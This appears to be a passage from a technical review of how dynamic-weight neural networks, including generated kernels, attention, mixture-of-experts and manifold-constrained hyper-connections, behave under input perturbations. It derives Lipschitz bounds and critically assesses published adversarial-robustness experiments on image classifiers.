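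This result allows the encoder $e$ and the generator $f$ to be as large as necessary, so it doesn't show that a hypernetwork needs fewer parameters in total. In a second result, the hypernetwork needs fewer even when all parameters are counted, but only for target functions with a suitable structure. Both results concern whether good weights exist, not whether gradient descent finds them, so they can't replace a trained static control.

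## Working out how a perturbation acts on generated weights

When the input of a layer $y = W(x)\,x$ changes from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the output changes by

$$W(x+\delta)(x+\delta) - W(x)\,x \;=\; W(x)\,\delta \;+\; \big(W(x+\delta) - W(x)\big)(x+\delta)$$

The first term is the convolution route, where the existing weights filter the perturbation. The second is the generator route, where the perturbation changes the weights and that change acts on the whole input. A tiny perturbation can therefore have a large effect if the weights change sharply in response or if the input is large.

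For a layer that mixes candidate kernels, the second term has a simple form when the perturbation is very small. As before, the mixing weights $\pi_k$ are a softmax of the scores $z_k$ divided by the temperature $\tau$. Let $\nabla z_k$ be the list of rates at which score $k$ changes with each input number. The mixing weights then change at the rates

$$\nabla \pi_k = \frac{\pi_k}{\tau}\Big(\nabla z_k - \sum_j \pi_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

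Multiplying each of these by its candidate's output $W_k x$ and adding them up gives the layer's full derivative:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = W(x) + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k \pi_k\,(W_k x - y)\,(\nabla z_k)^\top$$

The factor $W_k x - y$ is the difference between candidate $k$'s output alone and the blend's output. The second term vanishes if all the candidates give the same output for this input. It also vanishes if one candidate has all the weight, because $y$ is then that candidate's output and the other mixing weights are zero. A large $\tau$ makes the term small. A perturbation that raises every score equally has no effect through this term, since a softmax depends only on differences between scores.

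With two candidates, the second term becomes

$$\frac{\pi_1\pi_2}{\tau}\,(W_1 - W_2)\,x\,(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2)^\top$$

The product $\pi_1\pi_2$ is largest, at one quarter, when the mixing weights are equal. The layer is most sensitive where the generator gives about equal weight to two kernels whose outputs differ.

### A layer with one input and two kernels

Suppose the input is a single number, the candidate kernels are $+1$ and $-1$, their scores are $10(x-1)$ and $0$, and $\tau = 1$. The generated weight is $\pi_1 - \pi_2 = \tanh(5(x-1))$, so

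$$y = x\tanh(5(x-1))$$

For inputs well above 1 the layer copies its input, and for inputs well below 1 it reverses the sign.

| $x$ | Slope from the first term | Slope from the second term | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.99 | 0.07 | −0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.46 | 4.33 | 4.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.19 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each candidate alone has a slope of size 1 everywhere. At $x = 1$ the generated weight is zero, so holding it fixed would give a slope of 0, but the actual slope is 5. Moving the input from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by 0.51, compared with 0.1 for either candidate alone. At $x = 2$ the second term adds only about 0.002 to the slope.

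With $\tau = 30$, the same move changes the output by only 0.02. But the generated weight stays between −0.17 and 0.17 for all inputs from 0 to 2, so the layer has lost most of its ability to treat them differently. Training can also undo the protection, since only the ratio $z_k/\tau$ matters and the generator can learn larger scores. With a low temperature of $\tau = 0.1$, the slope at $x = 1$ is 50, but the second term has almost disappeared by $x = 1.1$.

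In this example the slope never exceeds about 5.2, but with more inputs it may be unbounded. In the XOR layer, $y = (1 - 2x_2)\,x_1 + x_2$, the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $1 - 2x_1$, which has no limit if $x_1$ can take any value. This happens even though the generator is smooth, because the weight it computes from $x_2$ is multiplied by $x_1$.

### Why pooling dampens some perturbations and not others

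When a generator takes a global average over $n$ positions as input, a change at a single position shifts that average by $1/n$ of the change. If every position changes by the same amount, the average shifts by that full amount.

Suppose the generator in the scalar example takes the mean $m$ of a 14 × 14 feature map as input, so that the output at position $p$ is $x_p\tanh(5(m-1))$. If all 196 values start at 1, raising one of them by 0.1 raises the mean by 0.0005 and each output by about 0.003. Raising all of them by 0.1 raises each output by 0.51, the same change as without pooling.

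Whether pooling counts as protection depends on how one measures a perturbation. By Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes, the uniform shift is 14 times as large as the one-pixel change. Pooling then has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sqrt n$, or $1/14$ here. Many attacks instead limit how much each pixel can change. By that measure the constant is 1, and shifting every position by the same amount counts as no larger a perturbation than shifting one.

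Independent random noise with standard deviation $s$ at each of $n$ positions moves the mean by about $s/\sqrt n$. However, a ReLU can turn this noise into a systematic shift. If a channel is zero everywhere before the ReLU, noise added to it averages out, but the ReLU removes the negative half and leaves a mean of about $0.4s$. A generator deep in a network may therefore receive a systematic change even when the noise in the image averages to zero.

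Generators like those in involution and the dynamic filters for language models compute each kernel from a single position. Without pooling to dilute it, a local change in the input affects the kernel at that position at full strength and leaves most other kernels unchanged.

### Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Self-attention fits the same formula, with the values replacing the candidates' outputs and the query-key comparisons replacing the scores. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention can enlarge a perturbation by an arbitrarily large factor.

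Their argument is short when each of the $N$ tokens is a single number. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $a\,x_i x_j$ for some constant $a$, and the output $y_i$ is the weighted average of all the tokens. If $x_i = 0$, every score is zero, all the attention weights are $1/N$, and the output is the plain mean. The slope at that point is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{N} + a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)$$

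The first part comes from the token's own share of the average and the second from the moving attention weights. The variance has no upper limit, so the slope has none either. With $a = 1$ and tokens 0, 10 and −10, the slope is 67. With tokens 0, 100 and −100, it is 6,667. There, moving the first token from 0 to 0.03 puts about 95% of the weight on the token 100, and the output rises from 0 to 95.

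One remedy is to bound the inputs. Transformers already do this because their normalisation layers rescale the tokens before attention, although the resulting Lipschitz constant depends on the range those layers allow. Kim and colleagues propose another remedy, L2 attention, which computes scores from the squared distance between query and key instead of their dot product. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens if queries and keys use the same weight matrix.

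### Local bounds for attention

Later work bounds the sensitivity near a given input or among inputs of limited size. In the bound that Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) derive in *SpecFormer*, quadrupling the number of tokens raises the limit about 16-fold, even if the overall size of the input stays the same. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved a much tighter one. If no token is longer than $R$, the Lipschitz constant is at most

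$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n}$$

where $V$ is the matrix that produces the values, $A$ combines the query and key matrices, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm, the most a matrix can stretch any input. Quadrupling the number of tokens $n$ now roughly doubles the limit.

They compared this prediction with the local sensitivity of attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2, on passages of up to 100 tokens. On ordinary text, the sensitivity grew roughly as the fourth root of the length, so quadrupling the length multiplied it by about 1.4. On inputs built to be difficult, it grew as the square root, as predicted. In trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than that, apparently because the tokens also became larger in longer passages, whereas the prediction holds $R$ fixed.

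Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, keep the two routes separate:

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X}\Big\| \le \|W_V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M(P_i)\|\Big)$$

Here $W_V$ produces the values, $P$ is the attention map, and $M(P_i)$ is the derivative of the softmax for row $i$. The norm of $M(P_i)$ is at most one half, which it reaches when two tokens share the weight equally. It is 0.02 when two tokens have 99% and 1% of the weight, and 0.005 when 196 tokens have equal weights. Many older bounds used 1 as the maximum. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also corrects this to one half.

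A small $M(P_i)$ doesn't guarantee a small bound, because the bound multiplies it by the squared size of the input. In Kim and colleagues' proof, the attention weights are all equal and the slope is still unbounded. Training gradients also pass through $M(P_i)$ to reach the scores, so a head whose softmax has become insensitive learns slowly.

Hu and colleagues cite an analysis whose conclusion seems to be the opposite, that attention is most sensitive when all the weight is on one token. Separating the two terms can explain the difference. If every position puts all its weight on the same token, the moving-weights term disappears, but changing that token changes every output, and $\|P\|$ rises to $\sqrt n$.

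### Does theory favour attention over convolution?

*Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* (Chen, 2024) compares the Lipschitz bounds of attention and static convolution for random weights. With 512 channels, eight attention heads and a weight scale of $\sigma = 0.05$, the bounds are about 0.74 for attention and 15 for convolution. Chen concludes that attention is inherently smoother.

That ranking depends on the chosen scale. The attention formula grows as $\sigma^6$ and the convolution formula as $\sqrt\sigma$, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ attention gives 47 and convolution gives 21, and convolution looks smoother. Both formulas are also upper limits with constant factors left out, so a smaller upper limit for one layer doesn't show that the layer is actually less sensitive.

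The experiments instead compare the shape of the data before and after each layer and record the largest relative jump between neighbouring layers. This value describes how a network transforms clean images, so it doesn't directly measure how the network responds to a perturbation. The largest vision transformer had the lowest value among the transformers and ResNets, which is meant to indicate robustness, but its accuracy fell the most under random noise, from 87.0% to 41.4%. The networks made only of attention layers lost no accuracy under that noise, but they classified just 34% and 12% of clean images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. These results therefore give little reason to expect attention to be more robust.

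### Limiting the size or the speed of generated weights

Some constraints limit how large generated weights can be, and others limit how fast they change. A softmax over candidate kernels limits the size of the weights, because the blended kernel can't have a larger norm than the largest candidate, which caps the term $W(x)$. Weights of limited size can still change quickly, as in the scalar example, where the weight always lies between −1 and 1 but the slope reaches 5.

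To limit the speed, a designer can bound each step of the generator and multiply the bounds. In squeeze-and-excitation, pooling contributes $1/\sqrt n$ by Euclidean length, the two matrices contribute their spectral norms, ReLU contributes 1 and the sigmoid one quarter. The channel scales therefore change by at most

$$\frac{\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|}{4\sqrt n}$$

times the size of the input change. Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its spectral norm to keep such products small. SpecFormer instead adds a penalty on the largest singular values, which equal the spectral norms, of the query, key and value matrices during training. Even with a slow generator, the input must also be bounded, since the weight change multiplies it.

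### DeepSeek's constraint on mixing matrices

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, constrain the size of generated weights in large language models. Most deep networks use residual connections, which add each block's output to its input and so let information pass through many blocks unchanged. Hyper-connections replace this single stream with several parallel ones. A generated matrix $H$ mixes the streams at every layer, and two further lists of generated weights control what the block reads and where it writes its output:

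$$x_{l+1} = H_l\,x_l + h_l^{\text{post}\,\top} F_l\big(h_l^{\text{pre}} x_l\big)$$

Without a constraint, the product of many mixing matrices can grow very large. In a model with 27 billion parameters, DeepSeek measured a peak gain of about 3,000, and the training error surged around step 12,000.

Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes every $H$ doubly stochastic: its entries are non-negative, and every row and every column sums to 1. Such a matrix has a spectral norm of 1, and so does any product of such matrices. The generator outputs unrestricted scores, and the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm exponentiates them and then rescales the columns and rows in turn. For example, it turns

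$$\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.50\\0.20&0.50\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0.62&0.38\\0.29&0.71\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\cdots\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0.67&0.33\\0.33&0.67\end{pmatrix}$$

After the second step the rows sum to 1, but the columns sum to 0.90 and 1.10. DeepSeek's version stops after 20 rounds, which leaves a small error in the column sums. Across the whole model this error builds up to a peak gain of about 1.6. With four streams, the method added 6.7% to training time. The score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, was 43.8% with ordinary residual connections, 48.9% with unconstrained hyper-connections and 51.0% with mHC.

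*mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) removes the remaining error by building $H$ as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Four streams have 24 such matrices, and any weighted average of them is exactly doubly stochastic. The method is a form of kernel mixing in which the permutation matrices are the fixed candidates. Yang and Gao report results at least as good as mHC's, with faster training in a simple implementation.

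*The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Li, Sha and Yang, 2026) shows that mixing under this constraint leaves the mean of the streams unchanged but shrinks the differences between them. With two streams and the final matrix above, each layer cuts the difference to a third. With four streams and no entry below 0.02, the differences fall to less than a tenth of their size within 30 layers, so early layers can influence late ones almost only through the mean. *oHC* (2026) avoids this loss by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every input.

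Bounding $H$ also does not prevent amplification by the other generated weights. In mHC, the weights that write a block's output back to the streams can range from 0 to 2. *Motif 3* (2026) narrows this range to between 0 and 1 during training, because values above 1 can amplify the outputs repeatedly.

None of these constraints limits how fast $H$ changes with the input. Suppose two streams have the values 10 and 0, and a perturbation raises the weight on the first stream's own value from 0.1 to 0.9. The first stream's new value then goes from 1 to 9, although $H$ is doubly stochastic both before and after the perturbation. The measured gain of 1.6 is for fixed generated matrices, so it covers only the first term of the derivative. Xie and colleagues designed mHC to stabilise training, and their results are not evidence that it makes a model robust to perturbed inputs.

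### Why the bounds rarely predict test results

A Lipschitz bound can guarantee that small perturbations won't change a classifier's prediction. If the correct class outscores every other class by at least 2, and a perturbation can change each of these leads by at most 10 times the perturbation's size, then no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the prediction. But computing the exact Lipschitz constant is intractable for large networks, even those with fixed weights, so researchers usually multiply bounds for the separate parts.

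The scalar layer shows how quickly this bound becomes loose. For inputs between −2 and 2, the generated weight is at most 1 in size and changes at a rate of at most 5, which gives a bound of $1 + 2 \times 5 = 11$. The steepest slope is only 5.2, because the weight changes fastest near $x = 1$ rather than where the input is largest. For two such layers in a row, the bounds multiply to 121, but the steepest slope of the pair is about 14. This is because the input at which the first layer is steepest produces an output of 0.2, where the second layer's slope is only about 1 in size. In real networks, the bounds are multiplied over dozens of layers.

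*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limited the weights of language models throughout training and used a modified form of attention. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, the bound had to be loosened to $10^{264}$, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee. Yet the largest activation in that model, on a batch of 393,000 tokens, was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The model was evidently operating far from its worst case.

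Bounds are more informative when they are small and training enforces them. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small static image classifiers with the same 45% accuracy but bounds of 15 and 7,619. The one with the lower bound withstood attacks better.

For a large network with generated weights, measuring the derivative at real inputs is usually more useful. Software can compute the derivative once in full and once with the generated weights held fixed, and the difference is the part that comes through the generator. But the derivative describes only the effect of very small changes around each input. For example, the scalar layer's slope of 1.002 at $x = 2$ doesn't show that its weight changes sign at $x = 1$.

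## Testing how such networks behave under noise and attack

A perturbation to the input of a dynamic layer can also change the layer's weights, but only experiments can show how much this matters in a trained network. Most of these experiments measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a set limit. The limit usually applies to the change in each pixel, and a common choice is 8/255, or about 0.03, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

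The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each and staying within the same limit. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better search might find errors that this one missed. A network can therefore look robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though small changes to the input would still cause errors, a problem called gradient masking.

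### Kernels rescaled by image statistics

Sun, Ozay and Okatani (2017) tested generated kernels in *HyperNetworks with Statistical Filtering for Defending Adversarial Examples*. Their generator takes the mean and standard deviation of each input channel. For a 3 × 3 kernel, it returns nine numbers between 0 and 1, which scale the nine positions of every filter. ODConv later used similar position scales. They trained the networks on ImageNet photographs, without any attacked images. On clean images, the generator raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 71.2% to 73.5% and ResNet-50's from 76.7% to 77.8%.

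For each pair of networks, they attacked 5,000 images that both the static and the dynamic version had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. The table shows the percentage of these images that were still classified correctly after the attack.

| Attack | ResNet-18, static | ResNet-18, dynamic | ResNet-50, static | ResNet-50, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit 0.02 | 10.5 | 44.3 | 28.5 | 42.4 |
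| FGSM, limit 0.1 | 3.5 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 31.2 |
| Five small steps | 6.2 | 37.6 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Random step, then FGSM | 1.9 | 28.2 | 9.9 | 27.4 |

These gains, which look large for a network that never trained on attacked images, came against attacks that were weak by later standards. The third attack took five steps of 0.001, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.005, a quarter of the allowed 0.02.

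### An attack that improves when it ignores the generator

Sun and colleagues then repeated the last attack on ResNet-18 while blocking part of the gradient. In one version the attacker used only the convolution route, and in the other only the generator route.

| Gradient available to the attacker | Accuracy of the dynamic ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|
| Both routes | 28.16 |
| Convolution route only | 2.6 |
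| Generator route only | 98.5 |

The static ResNet-18 kept 1.94% accuracy. The blocking affected only how the attacker built the images, and Sun and colleagues tested all of them on the complete network, with its generator working normally. The second row therefore shows real errors, within the same limit, on 97.4% of the images. The network's robust accuracy is at most 2.6%, so the attacker with the full gradient, which left accuracy at 28.16%, missed many errors.

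A correct gradient can produce a worse attack than an incomplete one, because a gradient describes very small changes and the attack takes a large step. Suppose that raising a pixel increases the error at a rate of 1 through the convolution route and reduces it at a rate of 3 through the generator route, but that the generator's effect stops growing once the pixel has moved by 0.005 in either direction. The full gradient is 1 − 3 = −2, so the attacker lowers the pixel. After a step of 0.03, the error has changed by −0.03 + 0.015 = −0.015, so the attack has helped the network. An attacker who ignores the generator raises the pixel instead, and the error grows by 0.03 − 0.015 = 0.015.

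Sun and colleagues did not measure how quickly the generator's effect levels off, so this is only one possible mechanism. The full gradient of a deep network also contains paths that run through the convolution in one layer and the generator in another, and these may mislead the attacker too.

They acknowledge that their network is as easy to fool as an ordinary one when the attack goes through the convolution, but they still count the result in the generator's favour because the generator weakens or disperses the attacker's gradients. This amounts to gradient masking, which offers little protection because an attacker who knows the network's weights can, with very little extra code, treat the generated kernels as constants when calculating the gradient.

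### Noise and a search without gradients

Two other experiments by Sun and colleagues don't depend on gradients, so misleading gradients can't explain their results. In the first, they added random noise to all 50,000 validation images. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the static ResNet-18 scored 48.4% and the dynamic one 52.6%. Part of this gap existed without noise, since the static network lost 22.8 points from its clean accuracy and the dynamic one lost 20.9. For ResNet-50, the static network lost 19.1 points and the dynamic one 16.8. However, the dynamic ResNet-18 lost slightly more than the static one at a standard deviation of 0.1, as did the dynamic version of a plain ten-layer network at 0.4.

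The generator therefore seems to give the ResNets a small but real benefit under heavy noise. This makes sense because the generator's inputs are averages over many positions, and independent noise partly cancels in an average. The benefit is little evidence of how the networks behave under attack, because random noise is very unlikely to point in the direction that harms the network most.

The second experiment provides stronger evidence. Its attack, LocSearchAdv, uses only the network's outputs. It tries changes to small groups of pixels, keeps those that most reduce confidence in the correct class, and repeats the search from the altered image. Sun and colleagues let it alter ten pixels per step for 150 steps, on 500 images. After the attack, the static ResNet-18 classified 51.8% of the images correctly and the dynamic one 75.2%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 47.6% and 67.6%.

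They suggest that the generated kernels shift as altered pixels accumulate, so the attacker's earlier estimates of which pixels matter become unreliable. If so, the generator obstructs this search much as it obstructs the gradient attack, and a longer search may still find errors. The attack also strongly changes at most 1,500 of 65,536 pixels, about 2%, while FGSM slightly changes all of them. The dynamic networks could be somewhat more robust to scattered changes, but this wouldn't support the claim that they resist gradient attacks, because the convolution-route images had already fooled the dynamic ResNet-18.

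### Detecting an attack before setting the weights

Adversarial training, the standard defence, creates attacked images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (Wei, Zhao and Li, 2023) argues that a static network faces this trade-off because clean and attacked images need different weights. The paper's AW-Net tries to give each kind of image its own weights.

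A separate ResNet-18, the adversarial router, takes the image and estimates whether it is clean or attacked. It also outputs a scale between 0 and 8 for every filter in the main network. The main network has two sets of batch normalisation, one trained on clean images and the other on attacked ones, and blends them according to the router's estimate.

The table compares AW-Net, which has 26.3 million parameters, with WideResNet-34-8, a static network with 29.5 million. Wei and colleagues trained both with the same method on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack is another multi-step gradient attack.

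| Test | WideResNet (%) | AW-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.14 | 93.08 |
| FGSM | 62.23 | 77.38 |
| PGD, larger steps | 50.74 | 50.93 |
| PGD, smaller steps | 53.69 | 52.37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.06 | 47.82 |
| AutoAttack | 46.63 | 44.56 |

AW-Net's 15-point lead under a one-step attack disappears under 20-step PGD, and AW-Net trails by two points under AutoAttack. Wei and colleagues claim a better trade-off based on the average of clean and robust accuracy, which is 68.8% for AW-Net and 68.4% for the WideResNet. However, a network can have a higher average and still be much less robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, AW-Net averaged 36.0% against 32.8% for a static ResNet-34, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 8.6% against the ResNet's 18.6%.

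The ablation raises doubts about the generated weights themselves. It reports the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD with smaller steps.

| Version | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Static ResNet-18 | 70.48 |
| Generated filter scales only | 68.03 |
| Filter scales, two normalisations in training, one in testing | 67.42 |
| Filter scales, two normalisations blended by the router | 72.73 |

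With dynamic weights alone, AW-Net did worse than the static baseline. It did better only when the router also controlled the normalisation. The study doesn't include a version with blended normalisation and static filters, so the dynamic weights may contribute nothing. A simpler system, in which a detector chose between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, reached 93.3% on clean images and 50.1% under the same attack. AW-Net reached 93.1% and 52.4%, so most of its benefit seems to come from detecting the attack.

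The robustness of AW-Net thus depends on its router. The router separated clean from attacked images almost perfectly, but the attacks in that test were not designed to fool it. To attack the whole design, Wei and colleagues added the router's training objective to the one that PGD maximises. Accuracy was 54.1% under this attack, compared with 52.4% under plain PGD. An attack that uses more information about the network should reduce accuracy at least as much as a simpler one, so this result mainly shows that the combined objective was a poor choice. A more demanding test would look for perturbations that change the predicted class while the router still classifies the image as clean.

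### Telling the network how strong the attack is

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, avoid the detection problem by having the user specify the strength of the attack. Their Threat Conditional Network turns this number into a scale and a shift for every channel, as in FiLM. They train the network on attacks of several strengths, giving it the strength of each attack as an input.

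The generator never reads the image, so a perturbation can't affect the output through the generator. Once the user sets a level, the scales are constant and the network is static. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

| Network | Clean images (%) | Attack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 95.09 | 0.00 |
| Trained on attacks at 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 |
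| Trained on mixed strengths, static | 87.59 | 39.21 |
| Conditional, level declared as 0 | 93.85 | 11.68 |
| Conditional, level declared as 8/255 | 87.44 | 45.16 |

When given the correct attack strength each time, a single network scores 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% under attack. If it is set for clean images but attacked, it scores only 11.68%. The network in the last row beats the one trained only on strong attacks in both columns. Its scales never change in that test, so this part of the gain must come from training on several attack strengths with conditioning.

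The conditioning changes the scales only slightly, with the average in each layer differing by less than 0.04 between the lowest and highest declared levels. The conditioning adds 4.6% more parameters and almost no arithmetic.

The method worked less well on Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet, where the conditional network's accuracy under the strongest attack was 21.82%, compared with 39.61% for a network trained at that strength. Hou and Liu leave unknown threat levels to future work and suggest detecting attacks as one option. If the detector read the image, an attacker could again influence the weight generator by altering the image, and the system would need the same tests as AW-Net.

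### Squeeze-and-excitation with adversarial training

Studies disagree about whether squeeze-and-excitation (SE) helps an adversarially trained network. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) proposes a variant called residual SE for adversarial training. According to *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the earlier paper found that the ordinary SE block reduced robustness on CIFAR-10 and added a skip connection around the block to fix this.

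Peng and colleagues got the opposite result on ImageNet. They added the ordinary block to ResNet-50 after each 3 × 3 convolution, with a generator whose hidden layer was a quarter of the input size ($r = 4$). Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.8% on clean images and from 30.6% to 32.6% under ten-step PGD with a limit of 4/255.

They attribute the disagreement to the generator's size, since the CIFAR-10 study tested only $r = 16$. When they varied $r$ from 2 to 64 on wide ResNets, robustness fell as $r$ rose and the hidden layer shrank. But robustness dropped below the static baseline only when $r$ exceeded 32, so the generator's size doesn't fully explain a loss at $r = 16$.

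The experiment also does not show that input dependence caused the gain. With $r = 4$, the blocks add only about 0.6 million parameters to a network of 26 million, but other small changes had similar effects. Widening the first convolution from 64 to 96 channels added only 0.01 million parameters and improved accuracy under attack by 1.5 points. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth activation function, improved it by 3.5 points and added no parameters. A version of the block with learned constant scales would have been a useful control.

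### Attacking the router or the expert

In a mixture of experts, a perturbation can change the weights applied to an image by sending it to a different expert. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, using networks where every mixture layer has two experts, each using half of the layer's channels. An attacker can change the routers' choices, cause errors in the selected experts, or do both.

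To separate these effects, they first trained an ordinary ResNet-18 mixture and then adversarially trained only its routers. Accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 37.6%, still well below the 47.7% of a static network half as wide. In 76% of attacks on the mixture with adversarially trained routers, every router selected the same expert as before, yet more than half of these attacks still caused a misclassification, purely through their effect on the convolutions. Adversarially training the experts as well improved overall robustness but made the routers easier to attack.

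Their remedy, AdvMoE, trains the two parts in turn:

1. It holds the experts fixed, creates attacked images for the current network, and updates the routers.
2. It holds the routers fixed, creates new attacked images, and updates the experts.

The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | ResNet-18, PGD (%) | ResNet-18, AutoAttack (%) | WideResNet, PGD (%) | WideResNet, AutoAttack (%) |
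|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, full width | 50.1 | 44.7 | 51.8 | 45.1 |
| Static, half width | 48.1 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 44.1 |
| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 45.6 | 40.4 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
| Mixture, AdvMoE | 51.8 | 45.1 | 55.7 | 45.9 |

With ordinary adversarial training, the mixture did worse than a static network the size of one of its paths, so input dependence did harm here. Alternating training reversed this, and the mixture matched the full-width network with roughly a third of its arithmetic or less. The size of the gain depends heavily on the attack. On the WideResNet, AdvMoE led the full static network by 4.0 points under PGD but only by 0.8 under AutoAttack. PGD evidently missed more errors in the mixture than in the static network, possibly because switches between experts are abrupt and the gradient does not reflect them.

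Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, had more success with ordinary adversarial training. They replaced whole residual blocks or single convolutions in ResNets with mixtures of experts and tested them on CIFAR-100. The mixtures improved robustness modestly under normal training and more under adversarial training, with the best results from choosing two of four experts. In a separate comparison, a single mixture near the end of the network worked better than two. Having fewer routers may explain why ordinary adversarial training was enough here, but the two studies also used different experts and datasets.

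In one version, the router had collapsed and sent most images to a few experts. These experts received most of the adversarial training, and some of them, used alone for every image, were more robust than the full mixture. Choosing an expert for each image therefore reduced robustness in this version, and a static network extracted from the mixture would have been a better defence.

### Errors that build up over a sequence

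State space models such as Mamba repeatedly shrink a stored state and add new information to it. The shrinking factor is either static or computed from each input. According to *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024), models without attention struggled to benefit from adversarial training. In the static models, fixed parameters determine a limit on the output error, which leaves training little room to reduce it. The input-dependent models avoid this restriction but may suffer from what the paper calls error explosion.

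For example, if the state is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, 0.5% of the original information remains after 50 steps. If a perturbation raises the factor to 0.95, 7.7% remains, about 15 times as much. If the factor did not depend on the input, the perturbation could change what enters the state but not how long it lasts.

Adding attention to these models markedly improved the balance between robustness and accuracy, but it also made them more prone to overfitting. The paper's explanation for the improvement is that attention rescales the output error during training. Attention maps also depend on the input, so this is another case where the particular mechanism matters more than input dependence in general.

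### Natural noise and corruption

*Bi-volution* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) claims that dynamic convolution is inherently sensitive to noise. This mainly concerns layers that generate a filter for each position, because the generator may mistake noise for image content and produce unsuitable filters. The researchers tested this on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity.

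A ResNet-50 with decoupled dynamic filters scored 79.1% on clean images and averaged 47.5% across the corruptions. It was less accurate than ResNeXt-50, a static network with grouped convolutions, under Gaussian and shot noise, but more accurate under speckle noise and on clean images, where ResNeXt-50 scored 77.8%.

ResNeXt also has a different structure, so this comparison doesn't show that generated filters caused the weakness. In the same experiment, the dynamic network appears to have outperformed a plain static ResNet-50 on every type of corruption. Isolating the effect of generated filters would require comparing the dynamic network with an otherwise identical one whose filters are static.

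The proposed remedy, Bi-volution, adds a static convolution alongside the dynamic one and sums their outputs. It also lets the generator read neighbouring positions. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose 1.2 points to 48.7%, but accuracy on clean images also rose by 0.5 points. The 3.0-point gain on the four types of noise is more convincing. Hu, Chen and colleagues measured the separate effects of the two changes only on clean images, so either could explain the gain on noise.

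The noise results of Sun and colleagues suggest the opposite, perhaps because their generator uses statistics of the whole feature map. Neither study establishes how the usual mixtures of candidate kernels behave. A search of arXiv found no tests from 2025 or 2026 of dynamic convolution itself under attack, corruption or domain shift, though other outlets may have published some. *Reconstruction-driven Dynamic Refinement based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) addresses domain shift in eye scans by generating filters from an estimate of each domain's data distribution. It notes that most dynamic convolutions adapt to a single image and not to a new domain. Given images from an unfamiliar camera, such a layer may produce kernel mixtures that it never used in training, which may not suit those images.

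### Attacks on running time

Networks that do less computation for easy inputs are vulnerable to attacks meant to slow them down rather than cause errors. Han and colleagues describe in their survey how an attacker can alter an easy image so that the network activates all its intermediate layers, or so that its early exits give confusing predictions. Ordinary adversarial training is not an effective defence against this.

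Attacks designed to cause errors have less effect on running time. In *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, Haque and Yang (2023) attacked static networks and fed the resulting images to versions with early exits. For two of their CIFAR-10 networks, 25% to 37% of the FGSM images left the network more than one exit later than the originals. On CIFAR-100 the share could exceed 45%. They judge the slowdown to be minor. They also designed an attack on the exits, which changes the prediction at every early exit but not at the final one. Networks with few, widely spaced exits were more vulnerable to it.

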